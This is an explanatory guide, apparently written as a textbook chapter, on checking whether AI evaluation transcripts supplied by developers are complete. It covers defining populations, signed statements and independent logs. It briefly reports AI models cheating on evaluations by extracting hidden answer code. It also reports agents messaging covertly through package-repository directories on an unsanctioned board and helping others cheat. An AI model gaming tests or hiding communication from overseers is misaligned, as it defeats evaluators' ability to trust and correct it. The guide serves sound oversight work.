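# Checking whether AI evaluation data supplied by a developer is complete

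## What a completeness check is, and what it is for

A completeness check is an audit procedure that tests whether a set of records contains everything it should. Auditors of AI systems need such checks because they mostly work from material that the developer supplies: transcripts of test runs, test cases, and tables of results. An auditor can judge what is in 1,000 transcripts by reading them carefully, but cannot tell from them whether the developer ran the system 1,000 times or 1,200 times.

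Missing transcripts can change a result. Suppose the system passed its test in 600 of the 1,000 transcripts, a rate of 60%. If 200 further runs exist, the true rate could be as low as 50% if they all failed, or as high as about 67% if they all passed. The problem is worse for an auditor who looked for some dangerous behaviour and found it in none of the 1,000, since it could have happened in as many as 200 of the 1,200 runs, or one in six. Missing transcripts don't affect a finding that the system did something forbidden at least once, because one authentic transcript is enough to prove it.

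An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a command line. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses "transcript" for the log of an agent's activity on a task: the initial instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. Each transcript covers one attempt, or run. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent, passes on its tool calls, and usually writes the transcript.

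The supplied set is what the developer gives the auditor. The population is everything that should be in that set under the agreed definition. Sometimes the design of a test fixes the size of the population. For example, the Institute ran nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks with ten attempts at each, which makes 6,390 runs. It had all the transcripts because it ran the tests itself. An auditor who received transcripts from a developer's test of the same design would at least know how many to expect.

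An independent record is a record of the same events that the audited party neither wrote nor could alter, such as a cloud provider's usage log. If the log reaches the auditor as a file from the developer, it doesn't fully meet this definition, because the developer could have altered it. Financial auditors face the same problem when a company gives them information that came from an outside source. *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, requires them either to test whether the company modified the information or to test the company's controls over it.

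### Completeness, occurrence, accuracy and integrity

A record can be wrong in several ways, and a check that finds one kind of error may miss others. For example, an agent might run ten times and pass four times, but the developer might supply a list of ten entries with six passes.

| What is wrong with the list | What happened | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run 7 is absent | The agent ran and failed | Completeness |
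| "Run 11" is present, marked as a pass | No such run took place | Occurrence |
| Run 4 shows a pass | The agent failed, and someone later changed the entry | Integrity, and with it accuracy |

The list is the right length because the invented run replaces the missing one. Counting entries would therefore not detect the substitution, even though the pass rate has risen from 40% to 60%.

An entry can be inaccurate even if its integrity is intact, for example when a faulty scoring script records a failed run as a pass and nobody changes the file afterwards.

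IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard on identifying risks of misstatement, draws most of these distinctions for financial audits. It sorts possible errors by "assertion", meaning a claim made in a set of accounts about the events behind it. Paragraph A190 of AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian equivalent of the standard, defines the assertions. Occurrence means that the recorded events happened and belong to the entity under audit. Completeness means that every event that belongs in the record is there. Accuracy concerns the amounts and other data attached to each event. Cut-off means that each event appears in the correct period. This also matters for test runs, because a run that started late on 31 March but carries an April date will look like a gap in the March records.

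Integrity is not one of those assertions, and auditors sometimes use the word broadly. In *IAASB Main Agenda (June 2019)*, a draft of the standard that Bahlmann and Minnaar (2019) prepared for the board explained "integrity of information" as completeness, accuracy and validity together. For machine logs, a narrower meaning is more useful, namely that nobody has changed the record since its author wrote it. Developers can support integrity in this sense with digital signatures and with hash chains, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before. These methods protect existing entries but cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves under stated assumptions.

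### The direction of testing

Whether a test can find missing items depends on where the auditor starts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2017), the Irish edition of the international standard on audit evidence, gives the example of accounts payable, the money that a company owes its suppliers. To check whether the company has overstated its debts, an auditor can start from the recorded debts and look for support for each one. A sample of those records cannot include a debt that the company left out, so to check for understatement the auditor has to start from other evidence, such as later payments, unpaid invoices or suppliers' statements, and look for the matching entries in the books.

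The same logic applies to transcripts. Suppose a cloud provider's log shows 1,200 runs and the developer supplies 1,000 transcripts, all genuine. An auditor who looks up each transcript in the log will find a match every time. That result supports occurrence, but it would be the same if the developer had withheld nothing. If the auditor instead draws 50 runs at random from the log and asks for their transcripts, about eight will be missing on average. The chance that none is missing is roughly one in ten thousand.

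Tracing records from the supplied set to an outside source tests occurrence, while tracing them from the outside source to the set tests completeness. Zhao points out that comparing an agent's log with an independent record in both directions tests both. Auditors call such a comparison a reconciliation when they also explain every difference they find.

More reading cannot replace the inward test. An auditor who reads all 1,000 supplied transcripts instead of a sample of 100 still learns nothing about another 200 that the developer did not supply. Asking the developer whether the set is complete is sensible, but IAASA warns that inquiry alone ordinarily does not provide enough evidence that a material misstatement is absent. Its standard also connects completeness with every later test. For example, if an auditor checks a population of payments for proper authorization, the results are less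 reliable when the population is incomplete. The US rule is more direct. When auditors use information that a company produced, PCAOB tells them to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over both.

These rules bind auditors of financial statements but not AI auditors. Their wording may change, since IAASB (2026) opened a public consultation in August 2026 on revisions to its audit-evidence standard and two related ones. The reasoning about direction would still hold, because it follows from the fact that a sample can contain only items on the list the auditor drew it from.

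### How a supplied set comes to be incomplete

Whole runs can be missing. A harness may crash before it saves anything, or an engineer may find a configuration error, rerun the batch and delete the first attempt. In a teaching example, Zhao imagines a server that loses an hour of logs during a storage migration. A developer can also remove runs because they look bad.

Many omissions fall between accident and concealment because someone removes data deliberately but for a defensible reason. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, a model labelled B4 refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, often repeating a variant of the same apology for hundreds of messages. The Institute kept these transcripts and reported the refusals as a serious fault in its results, since it could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had not tried. Another evaluator might have discarded the transcripts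 as invalid, which would have removed about 213 of B4's 710 attempts. If B4 had solved its task in 100 attempts (an invented figure), its success rate would then have risen from 14% to 20%, and a reader of the remaining 497 transcripts would have seen no sign that any were missing.

A transcript may also stop before the run did. This can be hard to spot, because many runs are short by design. The Institute's harness ended an attempt when the model submitted the correct answer, when the text outgrew the model's context window (the amount it can take in at once), or after 2.5 million tokens (small units of text). A transcript that ends for one of these reasons is complete, but one that an export tool has cut short can look much the same. The lost messages are also not a random sample. Most of the Institute's transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and three of the models wrote more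 long messages as a task went on, often to say that they were giving up. Anyone who received only the first 300 messages of each run would see less of that behaviour.

A run can look complete but be missing steps from the middle. In Zhao's teaching example, a signed agent log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The gap alone does not show whether the agent sent the fourth email outside its logged path, the log dropped the entry, or a person used the account. Data can also look incomplete when nothing is missing. In more than three quarters of the messages from one of the Institute's models, the commentary field was empty because the model wrote no commentary.

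Dropping a test case removes every run of it. This can be justified, because agent tests rely on a lot of software and a bug can make a task impossible to solve. But evaluators are more likely to suspect a bug when a task is failed than when it is solved, so even honest removals tend to raise scores. The best models in the Institute's study solved 55% of the 71 tasks at least once, or about 39. If an evaluator removed six unsolved tasks as broken, those 39 would be 60% of the remaining 65.

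The remaining kind of gap arises when the full set is too large to hand over and someone selects the relevant part with a search. Everything the search returns is real and on topic, but what it misses depends on the search terms. The Institute's own keyword counts show how much a search can miss. One common refusal sentence appeared in 10% of the transcripts of a model labelled B5, while a notice of a usage-policy violation appeared in 31%. If a developer had searched for that sentence and supplied the hits as "the refusals", it would have left out at least two thirds of the transcripts with a policy notice, or about 150 of the model's 710 transcripts. The Institute could run a second search because it had every transcript, but an auditor with only the hits could not.

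Most of these gaps have ordinary causes, and a gap looks the same from outside whether a disk failed or somebody chose to delete a file. A completeness check establishes that something is missing, and sometimes how much, but determining motive requires other evidence.

### Where auditors now depend on supplied records

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of companies that build the most capable AI models, describes one group of outside assessments as "confirmation". The assessor examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow, instead of applying independent methods. The Forum lists replication testing, methodology review and holistic review as forms of confirmation, and acknowledges the limits of each.

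Replication, which means running some of the developer's tests again, comes closest to outside evidence, but it produces new runs and does not recover old ones. The Forum notes that assessors more commonly repeat selected results than whole test suites, that they may need a near-identical version of the model, and that its outputs vary from run to run. In the earlier example, the developer reports 60% after leaving out 200 failures, when the true rate is 50%. If an assessor repeats 25 runs, the standard error is about ten percentage points, so a result of 50% would be consistent with the reported 60%. A larger replication might expose the discrepancy, but a changed prompt or a different model version could explain it as well as missing runs could.

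In a methodology review, reviewers check whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. They also look for gaps in coverage, but by this the Forum means untested categories, workflows and levels of user skill. The Forum accepts that this kind of review cannot catch errors that emerge only during testing. In a holistic review, reviewers follow the reasoning from results to a safety conclusion, watching for selective use of supportive data and for absence of evidence presented as evidence of absence. They can spot both in an argument, but if the data were selected before the documents reached them, the argument may show no sign of it.

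OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of this kind. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train it further to reach a "High" level of biological or cyber capability under the company's own risk framework. OpenAI did that adversarial training itself. Over several weeks, it then shared evaluation runs and details of its method with outside assessors, who sent back structured recommendations. Their comments led to changes in the final training process, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had declined the rest.

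OpenAI judged that assessors would contribute more by reviewing its evidence than by trying to repeat the experiments, which required infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. That is a fair argument about resources, and the review evidently improved the method, but it is unclear whether the assessors had all the rollouts. OpenAI did not say in its account how many it ran or shared, and it described no comparison with a record from outside the company. Its agreements also require assessors to submit their publications for its written approval, which covers confidentiality and factual accuracy.

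The same dependence can arise after an incident, as it did when outsiders examined transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It may also become more common in routine testing, because OpenAI hopes to extend the gpt-oss approach to other evaluations that outside parties cannot practically run themselves.

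## Defining the full set before asking for it

An auditor who asks a developer for "all relevant transcripts" leaves the developer to decide which transcripts are relevant. If the auditor later finds evidence of a run that is missing from the supplied set, the developer can say that it wasn't relevant because it was a debugging session or used an older model. Nothing in the request contradicts this, so the auditor can't use a missing transcript to prove that the set is incomplete. The request also doesn't specify how many transcripts there should be, so the auditor can't check for missing ones by counting.

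The auditor needs to define the full set of evaluation runs before requesting data, using criteria that a third party could apply to any run without asking the developer what the run was for.

### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao offers a general form for such definitions. A claim about an AI agent is auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent must meet, including its version
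- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain and which must have named writers
- the decision rule that turns those records into a verdict

All four must be in place before anyone reads a record. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails because it has none of them. The form is based partly on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of financial statements. Under that standard, a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting a job. Zhao adds the names of the writers because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

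An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met the policy. The claim is "contradicted" if the records establish that at least one authentic, in-scope action broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every in-scope action and each one conformed. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's model, the audited party's own records can never be enough to support a claim of compliance, because they may omit a violation. If the violation is the absence of something, such as a required approval, contradicting the claim requires a complete record of approvals for the period. Otherwise, the approval may have been given and only its entry may be missing.

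### The email example

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an imaginary firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao constructed the records for teaching and ran no agent. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3.

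The policy requires a grant for each such email, meaning a permission from the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a fingerprint of the file), and a signed-in person must have approved it before the email went out. Three records, each written by a different system, are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that all external email must pass through. In the case, the auditor then considers five states of evidence.

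In State A, the auditor has only the configuration. It allows the agent to email any domain and includes an approval step, but it does not record which emails were sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true. In State B, all three logs are consistent for one email. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash match. That email met the policy, but the claim about March remains unverified until someone matches every other delivery in the same way.

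In State C, one email is enough to contradict the March claim. It went to a press address on 6 March after a confirmation in the agent's chat interface. The gateway logged the delivery, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for it. The confirmation does not help the firm because P-7 requires a grant from the server.

In State D, as in State C, the auditor finds no grant for an email. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration, so a valid grant may once have existed. The verdict for the email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be an error. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate finding about record-keeping. State E is the mismatch described earlier between a signed agent log with three emails and a gateway log with four. The fourth email is also undecidable, because the gateway recorded only the account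 that sent it, and a person could have used that account. The auditor could have settled whether the agent sent the email if the gateway had also recorded which client sent each one.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch. Some narrowing is unavoidable, but it lets whoever drafts the claim leave out awkward cases. An auditor should keep both versions and report what the rewriting removed.

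### Rewriting an evaluation claim

The same form suits a claim about test runs, such as "these are all runs of model M on suite S from 1 to 14 March, including aborted and repeated runs". A suite is a fixed collection of test tasks. One possible version, with invented details, looks like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Inclusion rule, version 1: the supplied set contains a full transcript of every launch, whatever its outcome |
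| Actions and period | Every launch of checkpoint M-7 on suite S, release 2.1, that began from 1 to 14 March 2026, in UTC |
| Records and writers | Supplied set and launch list (the developer); usage log (the cloud provider) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish a launch in scope that has no transcript in the set; supported if the provider's log covers every launch and each one has a full transcript; otherwise undecidable |

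The violation here is also an absence, a transcript that is not in the supplied set. The auditor has the whole supplied set and can easily confirm that the transcript is missing if the delivery arrived intact. The problem in State E is harder to avoid. A provider's log may show that someone used model M on 9 March but not which tasks the model worked on. The entry could come from an employee's unrelated experiment, so it does not contradict anything until another record connects it to suite S.

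Both sides should agree on the rule before they see the data, because a choice that looks technical can decide the result. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) detected many runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting those runs as failures, METR's standard method, gave about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.

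METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data, and the 95% confidence interval then ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours. METR could compare the three treatments because it had the runs. If a developer discarded such runs before supplying a set, the auditor could calculate only the middle figure. The inclusion rule should therefore be broader than the scoring rule. The population should include cheating runs, labelled as such, and the parties can argue separately about how to score them.

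Published evaluations often lack the material that such a rule needs. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) examined whether claims from Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, could be replayed from released files. On one path of 114 cases, 103 stopped because something necessary was unavailable. Of these, 47 stopped because source files or observations could not be linked, and two because outcomes were missing and nobody had declared a rule for handling them. These counts describe what evaluators release and are little evidence of the tests' quality.

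### Choices that change the count

The first step is to define the unit being counted, because two honest parties can otherwise report different totals for the same events. A run may contain several attempts if the harness restarts the model after an error, and it may involve several agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. "All the data" could refer to any of these totals. It usually makes sense to count in the same unit as the comparison record and to include the number of messages per run, so that shortened transcripts are easier to spot.

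Dates need a time zone and a rule for runs that cross the boundary. In San Francisco, the period from 1 to 14 March 2026 begins at 08:00 UTC on 1 March and ends at 07:00 UTC on 15 March, because the clocks go forward on 8 March. If the developer selects runs by local time and the provider logs them in UTC, runs near both ends will seem to be missing or surplus. Selecting runs by start time avoids a dispute about those that finished after midnight. The boundary also needs to be in writing. For the Hugging Face investigation, for example, Wijk and colleagues give 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope, while Greenblatt (2026) describes 7 to 13 July as the period that OpenAI defined.

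A model's public name is rarely precise enough. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and to a version it calls "railfree", so a request for runs of "GPT-5.6 Sol" could mean either or both. The claim should also identify the harness and the budget, since they affect what the model can do. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its simulated cyberattack environments when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows. A complete set that mixes runs with and without compaction can still give a misleading average.

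Retries can raise a score without leaving a trace in the transcripts that remain. If a system passes 40% of the time, and engineers rerun every failure once and keep only the latest run, the pass rate rises to 64%, and the set still has one transcript for each planned attempt. The definition should include both automatic restarts and manual reruns, and each retry should carry the identifier of the run it replaced.

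The full set should include crashed runs, even though they often have no score, because a crash can result from what the agent did. Wijk and colleagues saw agents crash or end their own runs during experiments that helped other agents cheat. A definition that covers only "completed runs" would exclude that behaviour. If the harness saved nothing, the run should still appear in the count, with its start time and a note that no transcript exists.

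The hardest runs to classify are those made while engineers were still building the evaluation. Including them in a pass rate would mix broken tasks with working ones. Leaving them out of the full set could hide that the developer tried five prompts and reported the best. One solution is to establish when the tasks, prompts and harness became final, and label all earlier runs as development. The auditor can then exclude development runs from the pass rate but still search them for dangerous behaviour, which is relevant even if it occurred during development.

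### What to request with the data

A definition says which runs belong in the set, and the auditor then needs enough surrounding information to see whether the developer applied it. These items should arrive with the transcripts:

| Request | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The query or script that selected the data | Filters, date settings and limits on the number of results |
| The launch list, or the original run identifiers | Launches without a transcript, and gaps in a number sequence |
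| Counts by day and by status | Days with unusually few runs, batches with no crashes, totals that do not add up |
| Retention rules | Records that the developer's systems deleted before the request |
| Known losses | Periods for which an absent record proves nothing |
| A signed statement by the developer | The exact claim, and the person who answers for it |

The developer writes all of these records, so none is independent. They are useful because they have to agree with one another and with the transcripts, and an accidental omission will often create a mismatch. Someone who wanted to conceal runs could adjust every record, although that takes more work than deleting files.

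The auditor should read the query carefully because a single condition can exclude a whole class of runs. A filter for the status "completed" excludes runs that crashed, and a filter on the model's current name may miss runs logged under an older one. If the set contains exactly 1,000 transcripts, the auditor should ask whether the export tool stops at 1,000 results. The auditor should also watch the developer rerun the query to see whether it still returns the same number of results.

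If the harness numbers its runs in order, reviewers can check the identifiers for gaps. Suppose the last run before 1 March is number 4,310 and the first run after 14 March is number 5,511. There are 1,200 numbers between them, so a set of 1,000 transcripts, each with its own number in that range, leaves 200 numbers to explain. The check needs both outside numbers because a developer could supply runs 4,311 to 5,310, which have no internal gap even though the last 200 numbers are absent.

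A missing number does not prove that a run took place. The harness may assign a number before a launch that then fails, or several teams may share one counter. The developer should be able to account for the missing numbers, and the auditor can check the explanation against a launch list or another team's records. Looking for gaps does not work when identifiers are random or when the export tool renumbers the files consecutively, so the auditor should ask for the original identifiers.

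Even a full launch list may not cover every run. *What Does an Evaluation License?* says of its own method that evaluating every member of a declared list "does not certify family completeness", meaning that the list itself may have left something out. If an engineer started the model by hand, outside the usual launcher, that run would appear in neither the list nor the number sequence.

A developer that reports counts by status has to account for each launch. The 1,200 launches might break down into 1,000 finished runs, 140 crashes, 40 runs that an engineer stopped and 20 whose files were lost, which add up to the full total. If the 1,000 transcripts all come from finished runs, these figures contradict any claim by the developer that the set includes aborted runs.

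How much an auditor can infer from missing records depends on the developer's retention rules. If a system deletes crash logs after 30 days and the auditor asks for them on day 45, missing logs are not evidence that no crashes occurred. The auditor should ask the developer to suspend deletion as soon as they agree on the scope, or earlier if possible. For known losses, the developer should give the dates, the causes and an estimate of the number of runs affected, so that the auditor can treat them as in State D.

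When a developer passes on a provider's usage log, the auditor should ask where the log came from and how the developer received, maintained and processed it. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires financial auditors to understand the same things about electronic information that a company received from an outside source and gave to them.

### What a signed statement is worth

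A signed statement replaces an informal assurance with a specific claim by a named person. The signatory should repeat the agreed definition word for word, list the exclusions and describe how they checked them. Preparing the statement may prompt someone to search a forgotten storage folder. If a missing run turns up later, the developer cannot easily claim to have misunderstood the request.

A developer's statement that "no other runs exist" does not show that the set is complete. *Conducting Audits* (2025), part of the information security manual of New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, advises auditors to accept only verifiable information as evidence. By that standard, the statement needs testing, and auditors can partly test it against the launch list and the retention rules.

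METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during METR's evaluation of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. This is a reasonable use of assurances, since an outside tester cannot observe everything that happens inside a company. But readers of the public report cannot judge how much the answers were worth, because METR redacted the checklist's specific wording, as Lucas Sato explained in a comment on METR's behalf. An auditor who intends to rely on a statement should agree in advance that its text can be published.

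### Declaring what each record covers

A statement about the whole set can be true even when individual records in it are incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, require a "declared-scope predicate" for every record on which an audit opinion rests. This short declaration states whether the observation that produced the record finished, what population the record came from, and what was excluded, with a reason for each class of exclusion. They treat it separately from their grades of evidence, which concern who could have altered a record.

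The idea and the following example come from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a provider of verification infrastructure. Certisyn kept a register of 3,413 public web addresses and stored a digest, or fingerprint, of what each one returned. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the reading might have been partial. For 74 of them, the response was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most the instrument would read. The other eight exceeded the limit after the software decompressed data that had already been cut off.

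A digest of a shortened response correctly matches what the instrument read, and a signature on it would verify. But the record is evidence about only the beginning of the page. The figures come from a company measuring its own system, and the 2.4% of addresses affected is not an estimate of how often AI transcripts are cut short.

In Certisyn's data, file size was also a poor way to check whether two copies matched. Of 298 pages whose digest changed between observations, 294 had the same number of bytes as before, so an auditor who compared only the lengths would have missed nearly every change.

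Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule limits the conclusions drawn from a record with no declared scope to the part that someone observed. The auditor also reports what share of the important records have a declaration. For the March runs, the population field would name the 1,200 launches, and the exclusion field would list crashed, stopped and lost runs separately. A third party could then check whether the exclusions account for the difference between the stated population and the runs supplied.

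For transcripts, the field on whether the observation finished has to show whether both the run and its export finished. The developer should state the harness's limit, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 2.5 million tokens, and any size limit in the export tool. The auditor can then plot the lengths of the supplied transcripts. A cluster at the export limit suggests that the tool cut files short, and a cluster that matches neither limit needs an explanation.

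## Choosing and obtaining independent records

Launch lists, run counts and signed statements all come from the developer, so the auditor needs a record from someone else to check them against. Whether one exists depends on whether the system relied on outside services to run. If an agent is built on another company's model, that company records every call to the model, but if the agent runs on its developer's own model in the developer's own data centre, there may be no record outside the company.

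### The candidate records

In the table below, a sandbox is an isolated environment for test runs, a scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to machines, and accelerators are the chips that run AI models.

| Record | Who writes it | Who could alter it | What must leave a trace | What leaves none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server logs of an outside party that the agent contacted | That party | Its staff, or an intruder with enough access | Requests that reached its servers | Runs that never contacted it |
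| Model provider's call log | The company that serves the model | The provider | Calls to the model from the account | Calls from other accounts, and runs on a self-hosted copy |
| Network and package-repository logs | Whoever operates the gateway or repository, often the developer | The operator, and sometimes the agents | Traffic and downloads that pass through it | Work inside the sandbox, and traffic by another route |
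| Scheduler logs and accelerator telemetry | The operator of the computing cluster | The operator | Jobs that reserve machines, and activity on the chips | Single runs on a model server that is always on |
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider | The provider; the developer can alter its own copy | Metered use | Use of the developer's own hardware |
| Evaluation host's files | The host | The host | Runs that the host executed or received | Runs that nobody submitted |
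| Users' own copies | The users | The users | Nothing, since saving is optional | Internal tests, and conversations that nobody saved |

The model provider's call log is usually the best record for counting test runs, because a run cannot proceed without calling the model. A long run may make hundreds of calls, so the auditor needs a way to group the calls into runs. The log is not independent if the developer serves the model itself, as the largest AI laboratories do whenever they test their own models.

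An outside party's server log covers only the runs that contacted that party. If 300 of 1,200 runs sent a request to an outside website (invented figures), the site's log can help test whether the developer supplied those 300 transcripts, but not the other 900. The developer had no part in selecting the log's entries, so the log may also include requests from runs that the developer never listed.

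An auditor should ask who can write to a package repository, which stores software components that programs download, as well as who operates it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deployed the repository internally, and its agents needed only permission to install packages in order to create directories in the cache. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents posted messages to one another by creating these directories. The messages were valuable because they came from a different system than the transcripts, but they were not independent of OpenAI or the agents.

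Scheduler logs and telemetry are more likely to reveal a hidden training run than a hidden batch of tests. If several teams send prompts to one model server that runs all day, the scheduler shows a single long job. Two hundred extra test runs, each at the UK AI Security Institute's limit of 2.5 million tokens, would add at most 500 million tokens. That is far less than the trillions a large training run processes, and it could easily go unnoticed among ordinary fluctuations in the server's load.

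Cloud bills give totals for a period, which can limit how many runs are plausible but cannot identify a missing one. A user's saved conversation cannot show how many runs there were, but it proves that the supplied set is incomplete if it is authentic, falls within the agreed scope and is absent from the set. The auditor has to establish that the conversation is authentic, because a user can edit saved text.

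A company can also build a better record in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends sending every external action through an enforcement point that records the action before carrying it out. If the system crashes between the two steps, the log will contain an action that never happened, which the auditor can investigate, rather than omit one that did. This method covers only actions that pass through the enforcement point, so a run that stays inside the sandbox still needs another record.

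### Judging independence

Whether a record is independent depends on whom the auditor is checking. In Zhao's email example, the mail gateway's log counts as independent even though the same firm owns the gateway, because the audited party is only the agent and the team that runs it. An auditor who wants to know whether a company withheld test runs has to treat the whole company as the audited party. The gateway log would then be an internal record, however separate the gateway's team is from the agent's.

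Independence can also differ between the fields of one entry. In a cloud provider's log, the provider records the time, the account and the amount of use, but the developer's engineers usually choose the project label when they start the job. If the auditor requests every entry labelled "suite S", the developer has in effect decided which runs will appear. It is safer to request all entries for the relevant accounts and period, and ask the developer to explain any it considers out of scope. The list of accounts also needs checking, for instance against the provider's own list of accounts that the developer pays for.

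A cloud provider may own shares in the developer or depend on it as a customer. Such a commercial tie doesn't make the provider's log false, but the auditor should disclose it and look for a second record from a company without the same interest.

Even a fully independent record can miss events. The auditor can test for this by launching some runs and checking that each one appears in the record. If the record misses one run in ten at random, it has about a 12% chance of including all of 20 test runs and about a 0.5% chance of including all of 50. The auditor should launch the test runs through the same accounts and software as the developer's own runs, because a log that reliably records runs launched one way may miss those launched another way.

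### Evidence grades and the weakest link

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade a record from 0 to 3 according to the most powerful party whose tampering an auditor could still detect.

| Grade | Typical record | Tampering the auditor could detect | Tampering that would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | None | Any |
| 1 | An ordinary log under the provider's control | Changes by the agent | Rewriting by the operator, host or provider |
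| 2 | Signed entries, with a fingerprint of the log lodged with an outside witness | Also rewriting after the fingerprint is lodged | Fabrication before that point |
| 3 | Entries produced inside attested execution, where hardware certifies which code ran | Also fabrication before that point | Compromise of the hardware or keys behind the certificate |

At grade 2, the developer computes one fingerprint from all the entries and gives it to an outside party. If anyone later changes an entry, the log's fingerprint will no longer match the outside party's copy. At grade 3, the auditor can also confirm that the entries came from the expected program and were not typed in by hand. Even a grade 3 log may be incomplete, because some events may never have reached it.

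For completeness checks, the auditor should report who could have altered a record as well as its grade on the scale. A developer's ordinary harness log and an unsigned log that a cloud provider sends straight to the auditor both get grade 1, because the party that controls each log could rewrite it. But the developer can alter only the harness log, for example by deleting runs.

An audit opinion usually rests on several records. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's weakest-link rule, the opinion's evidence grade is the lowest grade among its "load-bearing" records, those on which the conclusion depends. They also grade who controls the auditor and how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, then take the lowest of the three grades. They reason that someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion will attack the weakest point.

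A better auditor cannot make up for a weak record. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's numerical model, a regulator-appointed auditor with the highest grade on the other two scales, but with only ordinary provider logs, detected none of the cases in which an operator had rewritten the log. This result follows directly from their assumption that detecting such a rewrite requires grade 2 evidence. The model's percentages come from parameters they chose, not from measurements of real audits.

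The rule takes the lowest grade among load-bearing records only, so a record that the conclusion doesn't depend on can't lower the grade. Suppose an auditor has a grade 2 call log that is enough to support the conclusion, and adds a grade 1 cloud bill that agrees with it. The bill isn't load-bearing, so the grade stays at 2. If the rule counted every record, the grade would fall to 1 even though the auditor had learned something.

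The rule gives a pair of grade 1 records from unconnected companies only grade 1, which understates their combined strength. If either record would reveal a hidden run, the developer must get both companies to alter their files, which is much harder than corrupting one.

The minimum is right when a conclusion depends on every record in a chain. For example, a provider's log may identify each call by a request number, while the developer supplies the table that links request numbers to test runs. If that table is false, a missing run can look like an unrelated experiment, even if the provider's log is secure. A sensible practice is to apply the minimum within each chain, then report how many unconnected chains support the same conclusion.

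Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the minimum only as a way to combine their three scales, and it was imperfect there too. Across all 64 possible combinations, it overstated the worst-case assurance given by the model in 26.6% of cases and understated it in 23.4%. Averaging the three grades overstated assurance in 92.2% of cases. Multiplying them overstated it in only 15.6% but understated it in 34.4%. Worst-case detection among audits with an overall grade of 1 ranged from zero to 51.6%, which is a good reason to publish the separate grades.

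### Records that fail together

Agreement between two records is much weaker evidence that they are complete when both depend on one pipeline. For example, one metering service may feed both a cloud provider's usage log and its monthly bill. If that service stops for an hour, the runs from that hour will be missing from both records, so an auditor can't treat their agreement as confirmation that either is complete.

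A formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander use for two reviewers who overlook the same fault can also estimate how many runs two records will both miss. If each record misses a share *p* of runs and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). For example, if there are 1,200 runs and each record misses 10% of them, both would miss about 12 runs with no correlation and 66 with a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 1, both would miss the same 120 runs, so the second record would add nothing. An auditor rarely knows ρ, but can look for what would raise it.

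To check whether two records are independent, the auditor traces each one from the file back to the event and marks every component that appears on both paths. A shared component may be on the auditor's side. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a verification program that reads records through the audited system's own connector is subject to the connector's faults, such as a limit on how much it will read. A shared filter has the same effect. If the auditor obtains call logs and bills for a list of accounts that omits one, both records will lack every run from that account.

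The best pairs of records come from recording processes that split early and so share few components. For example, a model provider's call log and the server log of a website the agent contacted share little beyond the agent itself, but they overlap only for runs that contacted the site. Pairs that overlap on more runs usually share more components, so the auditor may have to choose between a pair that covers most runs and one whose records are less likely to fail together.

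### Records that arrive through the developer

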